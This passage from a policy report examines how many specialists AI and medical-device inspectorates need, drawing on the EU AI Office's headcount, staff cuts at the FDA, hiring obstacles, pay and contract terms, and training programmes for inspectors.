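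An average can also hide the inspections that take the most time. The 18,000 hours in the example might consist of 80 light inspections at 60 hours each and 40 deep ones at 330. If ten of the light inspections turn out to need deep treatment, the total rises to 20,700 hours, and the inspectorate needs about 21 posts for the same number of inspections. A rule that sends every small subgroup to the statistician can also raise the total without adding inspections.

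The cheapest way to improve the estimate is to keep time sheets on the early inspections. Suppose the first ten take 150 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 90. The 95% confidence interval for the average then runs from about 86 to 214 hours, which corresponds to 11 to 26 posts. After 40 inspections with the same average and spread, the range narrows to between 15 and 22 posts. An inspectorate could reasonably hire 11 people immediately and decide on the rest once it has the records.

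### Estimates from other industries

Stein and colleagues also worked out staffing needs by comparison with other risky industries. They estimated how many people at each American regulator do audit work, divided that by the revenue of the industry it oversees, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American advanced AI industry's revenue in 2024.

| Industry | Audit staff at the regulator (FTE) | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Technical share of staff |
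|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI if the government examines the models itself. They call their figures rough approximations, and the calculations are rough. For aviation, they assumed that one large division of the regulator splits its staff evenly among three duties. For nuclear, they started from 36 people and an estimated market of $0.36 billion. That works out to 100 people per billion dollars, but they used 67, so the nuclear estimate deserves little weight.

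Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of inspections, as they acknowledge. When a developer doubles its subscriptions, its revenue doubles, but the regulator still has the same model to examine. The American AI industry has grown since 2024, so the same method would produce a higher estimate today even if the amount of inspection work had stayed the same.

A more basic problem is that the method measures how many people regulators have, which may be fewer than they need. An estimate scaled up from a short-staffed agency will also be too low.

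Regulators that examine products themselves need many people, most of them technical, while those that oversee private auditors need few. This pattern is a better guide for machine learning inspectorates than the exact numbers from other sectors. The American aviation regulator has about 1,800 people doing audit work. In accounting, where private firms audit the companies and a separate board oversees the firms, Stein and colleagues counted two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission whose job was to deal with that board. An EU authority that leaves the testing to notified bodies can therefore be small, as long as those bodies are competent.

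An inspectorate can also use the ratios to check its workload estimate. The medical device row works out to about 6.5 FTE per billion dollars of sales. If the 120 inspections in the example cover a market with $2 billion in sales, the ratio gives 13 FTE, close to the 15 from the workload calculation. If it gave 60 instead, the inspectorate would need to look for the mistake.

### The AI Office's headcount

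The AI Office has published more about its size than most inspectorates, but the figures cover different groups of staff. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the whole Office had about 85 people, with about 30 working on the Act. By autumn 2025 the total had passed 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

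Much of the Office does other work, such as promoting the use of AI, and only two units enforce the Act. One handles regulation and compliance. The other, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models control dangers such as cyberattacks. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) put the two units' combined staff at 71 in summer 2026. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the safety unit at 36 people at the end of July, while Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites a New York Times article from September that gives about 40. Staff changes or different ways of counting could explain so small a gap.

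The roughly 40 posts that the Commission has advertised for 2027 would go to the same two units, subject to the budget. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) described the expansion as 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which could suggest that they were about to start. The number 38 comes from *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (European Commission, 2025), a December 2025 presentation to member states. In it, the Commission asked for 53 FTE to supervise the products and platform systems that the amended Act would put in the AI Office's charge. It planned to fill 15 of the 53 by moving existing staff, which leaves 38.

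If these are the new posts, they will do little for the Office's original task. The two units would grow from 71 to about 109 people, but 53 of them would work on the new task. Assuming the 15 transfers come from within the two units, that would leave 56 people for general-purpose models and everything else, fewer than in 2026.

The Commission told the same meeting that member states would need a total of 117 FTE to do this work nationally, more than twice as many. It was defending its own proposal, but doing the work nationally would plausibly take more staff, because 27 authorities that each see a few cases would each need an engineer, a lawyer and a security specialist.

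Outside proposals are higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based this number on Virkkunen's promise of 200 people for the team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms, and asked for the same ambition. He also pointed to the British AI Safety Institute, which then had over 150 staff. By August 2025, renamed the AI Security Institute, it had about 250, about 90 of them technical. But the institute does research and testing and does not enforce a law, so its size is weak evidence for how many people an inspectorate needs.

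The estimates from Stein and colleagues allow a rougher but more relevant comparison. Forty people in the safety unit supply 480 staff-months a year, before leave and training. If the unit only judged results, at 3 to 20 staff-months per model, it could evaluate 24 to 160 models a year. If it ran all four kinds of demanding test itself, it could evaluate one to twelve. Forty people may therefore be enough to read developers' reports but too few to check them regularly. The Office can commission outside experts for some of the tests, but its own staff would still have to specify the work and judge the results.

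### The FDA's device staff before and after 2025

The FDA has decades of experience staffing its reviews, and its medical device workforce grew for most of that time. GAO counted 1,570 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal year 2008 and 2,540 in 2024, a 62% rise, and user fees from firms paid for most of the increase. The count includes everyone from toxicologists to clerks, so it cannot be used to tell how many could judge a machine learning model.

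Even near its peak, the device programme fell behind on recalls. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its part. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the agency missed this goal from 2020 to 2024, and officials blamed a lack of staff. Manufacturers recalled 3,934 devices in those years. GAO recommended that the health department, which includes the FDA, work out how many people and which skills recall oversight needs, and the department agreed. The programme had added about 370 FTE since 2020, apparently without such an estimate for recalls.

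The FDA did have an agency-wide Strategic Workforce Plan, sent to Congress in January 2024, which named artificial intelligence, data analytics and inspection among the skills the agency had to maintain. About a year later, officials told GAO that the plan was no longer current. In August 2025 they were still working to align the agency's approach with the new administration's priorities and the available money.

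In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of FDA employees on probation, which normally covers a person's first two years, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. They included digital health staff at the device centre. The agency later called many of them back. In March the health department announced a reduction of about 3,500 full-time-equivalent positions at the FDA, and in April a second round of cuts removed staff in regulatory, administrative and communications jobs.

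Probation is a particularly bad criterion for choosing whom to dismiss when an agency is building up a new skill, because the people with that skill tend to be the newest staff. In the 19-post example, about seven people are in training at any time. If the inspectorate dismissed all seven, it would lose only 3.5 FTE of current work, and the year's figures might hardly change. The loss would show two or three years later, when experienced staff left and nobody was ready to replace them.

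The April cuts had a different effect because they fell heavily on the device centre's management office, which handled staffing, travel and budgets, and on the office that trained employees. Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of the medical device inspectorate, told MedTech Dive that investigators came back from trips with thousands of dollars on their credit cards because nobody was left to process the expenses. Between February and April, investigators also needed approval for each trip. In the formula, productive hours per person fell and training time probably rose, so the remaining specialists could do less.

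Resignations and early retirements followed. MedTech Dive calculated from federal personnel data that the FDA lost more than 4,400 people, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the device centre lost more or less than the rest of the agency, because the data do not list it separately, the health department did not answer requests for a headcount, and the centre's annual report for 2025 left out the number it usually includes.

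The department says that the FDA is hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. The federal jobs site listed 13 FDA vacancies on 25 March 2026, but one advertisement can cover many posts, so both figures may be right. Sean Boyd, who used to run the centre's Office of Regulatory Programs, says it takes two to three years to train a new reviewer. On that estimate, most of the people hired in 2026 will not be fully productive before 2028 or 2029.

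### Why steady output does not show that capacity held

The FDA's 2025 figures look reassuring. The device centre authorised 124 new devices, about as many as in 2024. It sent 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall communications, more than the year before. Mecl said the number of medical product inspections was consistent with earlier years. Supporters of the cuts could fairly ask whether the agency had been overstaffed.

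The example shows how an agency can lose a fifth of its specialists and still complete the same number of inspections. Of the 19 specialists, 12 are experienced and seven work at half capacity, which gives 15.5 FTE. A 21% loss removes four people. If all four are experienced, 11.5 FTE remain, or 13,800 hours a year. The team can still complete 120 inspections a year, so the annual report would show no change, but only by cutting the time spent on each from about 155 hours to 115. If the inspectorate replaced all four immediately, it would still have only 13.5 FTE while the replacements learned the job.

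The lost hours are likely to come from work that nobody outside can see, such as repeating a test on fresh scans or taking a second look at a subgroup. MedTech Dive's interviews offer some support for this. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer who represents device firms, said that the FDA's letters about deficiencies in 510(k) applications had become less detailed. Another lawyer, Jason Brooke, described a client who received the FDA's views on an analysis of its AI's performance and found a year later that the agency had changed its expectations for the performance targets. Lawyers for applicants have an interest in more attentive reviewers, and these two gave examples rather than rates. Still, one would expect performance targets to change when a new reviewer takes over a file from someone who has left.

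Staff can also fill the gap with unpaid work. Mecl said that investigators were taking on more hours and responsibilities, and that the agency might be burning them out. Output in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to output in 2027, especially if the people working the longest hours leave next.

The mix of work matters too, but the total number of inspections doesn't reflect it, because a foreign inspection and a domestic one each count as one. There were fewer foreign inspections in 2025, and Mecl thought this might have freed time for domestic ones.

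Some of the counts depend more on manufacturers than on the FDA. Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of the 3,934 recalls that GAO studied. A rise in recall communications may mean only that more devices failed. Warning letters usually follow inspections that took place months earlier, so part of the 2025 total reflects work by people who have since left.

The way an agency defines an inspection can inflate its count, even without cuts. From 2018 to 2023, nearly a third of the domestic food inspections that the FDA counted towards its legal target were attempts, in which an investigator arrived but could not inspect, for example because the plant was not operating that day. Before the 2025 cuts, GAO also reported that departures of investigators had reduced the number of clinical research and drug factory inspections. A falling count is therefore good evidence of lost capacity,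 but a steady count is weak evidence that capacity has held.

To judge whether it has enough specialists, an inspectorate can record specialist hours per case and the share of cases in which its own staff ran a test. It can also have a second team re-examine a random sample of closed files each year and count the faults that the first team missed. Thirty files with no missed faults would prove as little about the first team as 30 error-free readings do about a model, so the sample has to be larger than most managers would like. An agency that has just lost a fifth of its staff would find it hard to justify the time, which is a reason to start these reviews before any cuts.

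### Shortfalls at national authorities

Britain has no single AI regulator, but at least 13 existing regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI. In February 2026, three of them gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on human rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called resources the main obstacle. The commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson said amounts to a 35% cut. If pay had followed prices, a budget that employed 100 people in 2012 would now employ 65, including any machine learning specialists. The regulators told the committee that the law was largely adequate, but that much of their enforcement happens only after harm has occurred because they lack capacity.

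Agencies asking for money have a motive to describe themselves as underfunded, so testimony of this kind is best read alongside their budgets. The frozen £17.1 million budget is stronger evidence than the complaint about it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties surveyed the bodies that were to receive powers under the AI Act to protect fundamental rights. Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025) reported that seven bodies replied, and that none had received extra resources or any sign that they would soon. The government had told some of them that it did not intend to provide any. According to the council, only the Data Protection Commission among them had the necessary expertise in AI. The survey dates from July 2025, a year before the powers were due to begin. The council campaigns on these issues, but the count of bodies without extra resources does not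 depend on its judgement.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and staff. Each authority must have enough people permanently available who between them understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. States must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The Act sets no staffing number and does not define "adequate". A state that reports that three people are sufficient is therefore hard to contradict, unless it must also report how many cases it expects and how many hours it allows for each.

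In a small authority, the formula can call for fewer people than the specialties an inspection requires. An authority that expects eight inspections a year at 150 hours each needs one FTE. Under the division of hours in the example, that person would have to spend 47% of their time as a machine learning engineer, 20% as a statistician, 20% as a radiologist and 13% as a security engineer. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, but the work may justify only a few specialists in total, who would be more useful in one place than spread among the authorities.

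Timing makes the shortage worse. If specialists take two and a half years to become fully productive, as the FDA's investigators do, those needed for the standalone high-risk rules in December 2027 should have started in June 2025, two months before states had to name their authorities. Engineers who already know machine learning may learn inspection faster. But an authority that hires its first specialists in January 2027 will start with only new recruits. If they work at half capacity, the 15 FTE of work in the example would take 30 people in the first year, and with 19 the authority could complete about 76 of its 120 inspections.

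## Recruiting and keeping specialists

An authority that wants specialists in place in January 2027 has to start recruiting long before then. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the AI Office planned to hire 53 more staff. The call for the roughly 40 posts for 2027 closed on 8 September 2026. If those posts are among the 53, the first recruits will arrive at least 14 months after the plan was reported. Authorities lose candidates at every stage of this process, and some of those losses cost far less to prevent than others.

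### Where candidates drop out

Most of the world's machine learning engineers cannot apply for these posts because the European Commission requires EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with a European nationality is very small. Recruiters also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule requires this and attributed it to an implicit political desire.

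The citizenship rule has exceptions. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, notes that EU institutions may employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but doing so carries a political risk. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a post with a say in penalties for big technology firms. She withdrew after French President Emmanuel Macron and others objected to hiring a non-EU candidate. The objection has some force for officials who decide on fines against American companies, but much less for an engineer who checks a test set for duplicate scans. An authority could therefore open its technical posts to all nationalities and reserve the decisions for citizens.

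Eligible candidates have to register both in the database of EPSO, the EU's selection office, and on a form for the AI Office. When a post becomes free, the Office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those candidates to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both, but passing does not guarantee an offer.

An engineer who already has an offer from a company has little reason to wait through a slow hiring process. Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates had taken other jobs in the meantime. If 10% of the good candidates accept another job each month, 73% are still available after three months and only 43% after eight. The strongest probably go first, because they get the most offers.

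A standard test treats applicants from 27 countries alike and makes favouritism harder, which matters for a body that can fine firms. But it shows little about whether someone can examine a machine learning system. At little expense, an authority could add a work sample, such as two hours reviewing a test report altered so that some patients appear in both the training and the test data. It could also run all its tests before it has a vacancy, so that only the interview remains when a post opens.

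Pay depends on the type of contract as well as on education and experience. The specialists wanted for 2027 will be contract staff, whom the EU generally pays less than its officials. In May 2025, however, the European Commission (2025) advertised a post in the compliance unit for a temporary agent, who would be on the officials' pay scale. Two people could therefore do similar work for different salaries.

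Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's recent job advertisements, with little tax to pay. A person taxed at 40% elsewhere would need to earn $200,000 to take home $120,000. Because EU staff pay some tax, the top of the range is worth somewhat less than a $200,000 salary taxed at that rate. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said such salaries would be good in almost any other sector, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Baneth added that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to negotiate.

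The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. A specialist who gives up a permanent job to take it has no guarantee beyond the first year. The six-year limit also hurts the employer, because people leave soon after they become fully useful. The table applies the earlier staffing formula to 15 FTE of inspection work, with recruits at half capacity for their first two and a half years.

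| Terms | Average stay | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts, 15% leave each year | 6.7 years | 18.5 |
| Six-year limit, nobody leaves early | 6 years | 19 |
| Six-year limit, 15% also leave each year | 4.2 years | 21.5 |
| Three-year contracts, everybody completes them | 3 years | 26 |
| Two-year contracts, everybody completes them | 2 years | 30 |

In this example, the six-year limit reduces staffing by three posts if people also leave at the usual rate. Limits do let an authority change its mix of skills as the technology changes, and they may suit researchers who prefer a few years in government to a career there. Short contracts are also much less of a drawback for people who already know how to inspect. But if all 40 people recruited in 2027 stayed the full six years, they would all leave in 2033.

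Location is the last obstacle. Pal said that sought-after European experts often moved to the United States for higher pay or chose London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona over Brussels. The Commission also employs technical staff in Seville, at its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps to enforce the EU's law on online platforms. FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* put the centre's staff at 35 in late 2024 and reported that it too struggled to compete with private salaries when hiring, so an attractive location does not solve the pay problem.

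### Two senior vacancies and the pace of hiring

The AI Office opened in mid-2024 without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the names were not expected until the summer. The safety post took about 18 months to fill. Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reported that in December 2025 it went to an official with two decades of experience in digital policy.

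The Commission took longer to appoint the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission looked first among the EU's own staff, found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders. A vacancy notice at the end of 2024 drew dozens of applications, but in May 2025 the post was still empty, and the Commission said it would prefer a European. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his research as verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random. Neither post was filled when the rules for general-purpose models took effect a year earlier.

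Vacancies at the top can slow hiring further down. The Future of Life Institute (2024) argued that leaders with a deep understanding of AI would help the EU AI Office win support for its mission. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the delay in filling top posts when the Office was just over 100 days old. It noted that the American AI safety institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as head of AI safety within a few months. But hiring quickly did not prevent later gaps. Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that the American body had nobody in charge.

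Below senior level, the AI Office has grown steadily. When it opened, it planned to have 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Euronews, 2024). In May 2025 it intended to reach 140 by the end of that year, but it did not get there until 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit. The Office therefore gained a net 85 or so people in 26 months, just over three a month. Recruiting 40 people in 2027 would mean about the same pace, so the plan is realistic, although the Office will also have to replace people who leave.

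The Commission has hired faster for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), under much the same staff rules. *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine* (Steger and Khan, 2025), a question from two members of the European Parliament who oppose the law, reports that the team had 100 staff in 2024 and 150 in January 2025. Virkkunen had promised 200. The team has a funding advantage, because the Commission charges the largest platforms a fee for their supervision, and it may need fewer machine learning specialists. Still, the comparison suggests that citizenship rules and pay scales explain only part of the AI Office's difficulty in hiring.

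### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits many of the same people, began in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay above normal civil service rates, and it advertises that it can hire nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a start-up, without much of the usual bureaucracy.

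According to the Centre for Future Generations, the institute made experience at leading AI companies one of its main measures of hiring success, and in under three months it hired people with more than 50 years of it between them. That could be ten people with five years each, so the early achievement was a small, well-chosen staff. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that Leung had become vice-chair by September 2026.

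The institute is also an imperfect model for an inspectorate's hiring because it enforces no law. Its researchers can choose questions that interest them, while inspectors must take the cases they are given and write findings that hold up in court. A regulator that copied the institute's pay and speed could therefore still lose candidates who want to do research. Nationality and past employers also matter less at the institute, because its staff cannot fine foreign companies, and a former OpenAI engineer who studies OpenAI's models there does not decide whether the company has broken the law.

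The AI Office and the British institute compete directly for staff. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way. Losing two of its roughly 125 staff is a small loss for the AI Office, unless both were among the few people able to run a model evaluation.

### Ways to fill a post

Special pay scales address the most obvious obstacle to recruitment, which is low government pay. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 allows the FDA to hire scientific and technical staff for its work on medical products without following the ordinary federal hiring rules, and to pay them up to the President's salary of $400,000. Research Professional News' *Government committee recommends rewriting civil service rules for AI specialists* describes a similar March 2024 proposal in France to let public research institutions pay AI scientists more than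 their peers and spare them some administrative work.

The usual objections to a higher pay scale for specialists are that paying an engineer twice the lead inspector's salary causes resentment, and that every department will soon reclassify its staff as data scientists to qualify. An authority can limit the second problem by tying the higher scale to a practical test instead of a job title. The power to pay more does not guarantee a full team, since the FDA had trouble recruiting and retaining staff for years after gaining it.

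Fixed-term fellowships suit people who want to spend a few years in government and then return to research or industry. The US Digital Corps, a two-year programme for people early in their careers, had placed AI experts at regulatory agencies by late 2024, according to FedScoop. Data protection authorities have also used fellowships, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office took on the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns as a research fellow to help work out how to audit AI. Its French counterpart, the CNIL, set up a more permanent AI department in 2023, with five lawyers and engineers. Fellowships work best for a defined task, such as writing a test method, because a fellow who has to learn inspection from scratch will leave before finishing learning it, as the table shows.

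Financial supervisors can recruit from banks' model validation teams, whose members already know how to look for faults in other people's models. Bank salaries are also easier to come close to matching than those of AI companies. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau joined three other agencies in a 2024 call to strengthen their technical capacity and promoted jobs in public interest technology.

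In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another. The European Commission (2025) sought a seconded national expert for one of the AI Office's policy units, with applications due by 25 November 2025. The expert's home authority normally keeps paying the salary, so the Commission's pay scale matters less, and the authority gets back someone who has seen how the AI Office works. But a country with three specialists loses a third of its capacity when it lends one.

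Universities and companies can lend staff on similar terms. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes British and Singaporean schemes that bring in people from the private sector, and a Canadian one that aims to place 50 outside leaders in the public service. Secondees from regulated firms have a conflict of interest. Some authorities respond with cooling-off periods, which bar staff from joining a regulated firm for some time after they leave. Von Knebel warns that these can deter recruits by narrowing their later careers. Secondees also take their knowledge with them unless somebody writes it down. A secondment agreement could require them to hand over their test code and case notes and train a successor before they leave.

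Shared posts suit small authorities. Two regulators that each need a half-time statistician can offer one full-time job with varied cases instead of two part-time jobs that few people would want. They have to agree in advance who decides on promotion and whose inspection comes first when both are urgent. Without a rule on priority, the inspections of the authority that pays the salary will usually come first. They also have to check whether the law lets the statistician use what one regulator has learned in a case for the other.

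Hiring juniors and training them avoids most of the competition on pay, but it works only if experienced staff have time to teach and the juniors stay. If a junior takes two and a half years to train and averages half a trained specialist's output during that time, they will have done 1.75 years' worth of work after three years and 3.75 after five. Because those two extra years more than double the work done, a pay rise in the third year is probably better value than a higher starting salary.

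### Why specialists leave

The effects of staff departures, such as the FDA's missed inspections, are better documented than their causes. The FDA's trouble recruiting, retaining and training staff predates the 2025 dismissals, since GAO's February 2026 review of the agency draws on reports issued between January 2020 and January 2025. By December 2025 the FDA had not fully implemented most of GAO's recommendations.

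Pay is the cause people name most readily. In May 2025, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the AI Act, said that countries already struggling to fund their data protection agencies were losing technical staff to companies that can pay exponentially more (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*). Zenner knows the field well but gave no figures.

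Travel is a burden on investigators, as the unpaid expenses at the FDA showed. An inspectorate can spare its machine learning specialists most travel, because they can often examine data and test reports from the office while the investigator visits the factory. Job insecurity is harder for an inspectorate to fix. Since the dismissals, a cautious engineer would reasonably refuse a post at the FDA or ask for more money to accept it.

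A lack of technical work may drive out the people an inspectorate most wants to keep. Clara Helming, of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, told FedScoop that the Seville centre's publications were largely systematic reviews and traditional academic work and did not draw on its privileged access to the platforms, possibly for legal reasons. Helming could not see the centre's confidential work on investigations, which may be more interesting. But a researcher who joins to publish discoveries from inside the platforms will probably be disappointed, so managers should explain the limits on publication at the interview.

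Exit interviews help only if the inspectorate puts the same questions to specialists who stay. If 70% of leavers complain about pay and so do 70% of those who stay, pay does not explain who leaves. Turnover rates are also imprecise for small teams. If four of 19 specialists leave in one year, the rate is 21%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 43%. An inspectorate needs several years of records, or records pooled with other authorities, to tell whether high turnover in one year was chance or a lasting problem with the employer.

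### Whether regulators can compete at all

Regulators pay too little to recruit most of the people who train the largest models. The top of the AI Office's advertised range is less than an eighth of a million-dollar package, and even the FDA's $400,000 ceiling is less than half of one. Some of these people come anyway. Simon Möller joined the AI Office from Google, and Irving and Leung made similar moves in Britain. An authority can hope for a few such recruits but should not build its staffing plan on them.

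Most inspections need specialists who mostly work outside AI companies. Examining an X-ray program or a credit model takes an engineer who can rerun a test, a statistician, and a clinician or lending specialist. Regulators can clearly recruit academics, since the AI Office's salaries are decent by university standards and its scientific adviser came from Oxford. Helming said the Seville centre also seemed to be staffed by former academics. Security specialists have good offers elsewhere, but Pisonero Hernández reports that, according to the Commission, most of the safety unit's 40 or so staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Clinicians may prefer working one day a week to a full-time post because they can keep seeing patients.

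A White House task force accepted in 2024 that the US government could not match private salaries and suggested incentive pay, flexible pay and remote work instead, according to FedScoop. Inspectorates can also offer work that companies cannot, since an engineer at one developer sees that firm's models, while the AI Office can now demand access to models from all developers. Nobody seems to have measured how much salary people will give up for such work, and the well-known recruits from AI companies show only that some will. An authority can collect better evidence by asking everybody who turns down an offer what would have changed their mind.

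Zenner expected authorities to need two to three years to build their capacity. An authority that starts recruiting in early 2027 cannot train juniors in time for the first high-risk cases, so secondments and shared posts are its best chance of having experienced people on those cases.

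## Training the inspectors already in post

The inspectors an authority already employs know the law, the firms and how an orderly file can mislead. Many of them know too little about machine learning to ask a firm the right question and recognise a poor answer. They can learn enough to do so in less time than a recruit needs to learn inspection, which takes an FDA reviewer two to three years. A good course can teach an inspector to notice that a firm tested the wrong version of a model, but rerunning the test still requires an engineer.

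Banking supervisors have described their training in some detail. For *Smart supervision*, a Financial Stability Institute study, Crisanto, Ehrentraud and colleagues (2025) surveyed nine authorities in early 2025: the European Central Bank's supervisory arm and authorities in Canada, Ghana, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Spain and Zambia. The study collects what looked like good practice from the authorities' descriptions of their own programmes. It does not measure whether bank inspections improved afterwards, so it is stronger evidence of what authorities do than of what works.

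### Writing down what each role must be able to do

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has an unusually detailed competency framework, which lists more than 150 competencies for technology roles and describes each at five levels. A cybersecurity consultant, for example, needs skills in cloud security and risk assessment, and a senior consultant generally needs a higher level in both. The list does not apply to ordinary bank supervisors, but all staff need six digital competencies, including AI literacy and data literacy. A separate framework sets out the technical skills that staff in other roles must have or should aim for.

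Most inspectorates could not keep 150 entries up to date, and they do not need to. The wording of the entries matters more than their number. Crisanto and colleagues offer a model table of AI skills in which front-line supervisors should be "able to have an informed discussion" with firms about their use of AI. Two managers could easily disagree about whether an inspector can do that. An entry is more useful if it describes something that somebody can watch the inspector do. For a device inspectorate, part of the table might look like this.

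| Task | All staff | Inspectors of affected products | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Explain why a firm must test a model on data it has not learned from | Compare two patient lists and find the overlap | Search the images for near-duplicates and giveaways |
| Measured performance | Explain how a model can be 95% accurate and still miss most sick patients | Calculate sensitivity and its interval from raw counts | Judge whether the test was large enough, and repeat it |
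| Change control | Recognise retraining as a change to the product | Match the version in use with the version tested | Decide whether a change needs a new test |
| Drift | Explain why an unchanged model can get worse | Find the firm's alarm threshold and what it did each time the model crossed it | Judge whether the monitoring could detect a real decline |

The middle column is the relevant one for inspectors already in post. Everything in it is close to work they do now, such as comparing lists, dates and versions.

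### Measuring the gaps

In February 2025 Peru's financial supervisor started a programme to teach data skills across the organisation. Six months later it asked participants to assess their own skills, and the largest gaps they reported were in analysing and processing data. It planned to test their technical skills in 2026. In Singapore, staff and their managers identify skill gaps together, while Ghana's central bank interviews its departments to find them.

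Asking inspectors about gaps in their knowledge is easy, but they can only report the gaps they know about. An inspector who doesn't know that the same patients can appear in both the training and the test data cannot know that they would miss this problem, and their manager may not know either. A survey will probably show that inspectors are worried about statistics, because they remember finding it hard at university.

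A short mock file is a better starting point. Suppose 60 inspectors each spend an hour on the same file. If 50 notice a missing signature, 35 notice that the firm never retested a retrained model, and nine notice the overlap in the patients, the course can skip signatures and spend a day on data. If the largest gap is in the specialist column, a course may be the wrong remedy. Singapore's authority prefers to train its own people but hires when it has to close a gap quickly or training cannot close it.

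### Teaching in tiers

Ghana's central bank divides the courses for its banking supervisors into foundational, intermediate and advanced. Foundational courses are the easiest to buy. The European Central Bank (ECB) offered all its staff a two-month online course from the business school INSEAD on innovation and the non-technical basics of AI, with up to 300 people in each intake. It has also used a one-day on-site course.

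Authorities find the middle tier of training harder to provide because trainers must know both machine learning and inspection. At the ECB, technology staff and the personnel department choose training topics together each year and then search the market, but the ECB told Crisanto and colleagues that it struggles to find trainers who meet its specific needs. Peru has responded by training its own data experts to teach. Smaller authorities can also send people to shared courses. Singapore has run a three-day workshop on supervising banks' technology 14 times, for more than 400 regulators in total, and the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy has an advanced topic on supervising and regulating AI.

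An inspectorate can also have an engineer and an experienced inspector teach the class together. The engineer can show how leaked test data raise a model's score, and the inspector can show which two documents in a real file would reveal the leak.

Teaching in tiers takes a lot of working time, which budgets often leave out. Suppose 200 staff take a one-day course, 60 of them take five more days, and ten of those take another 20. The total is 700 days, or 5,600 hours. At 1,200 hours of casework per person per year, that is nearly five people's casework for a year, most of it from the 60 people who train for more than one day. Several authorities in the study named students' and teachers' lack of time as an obstacle.

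### Using AI and inspecting it

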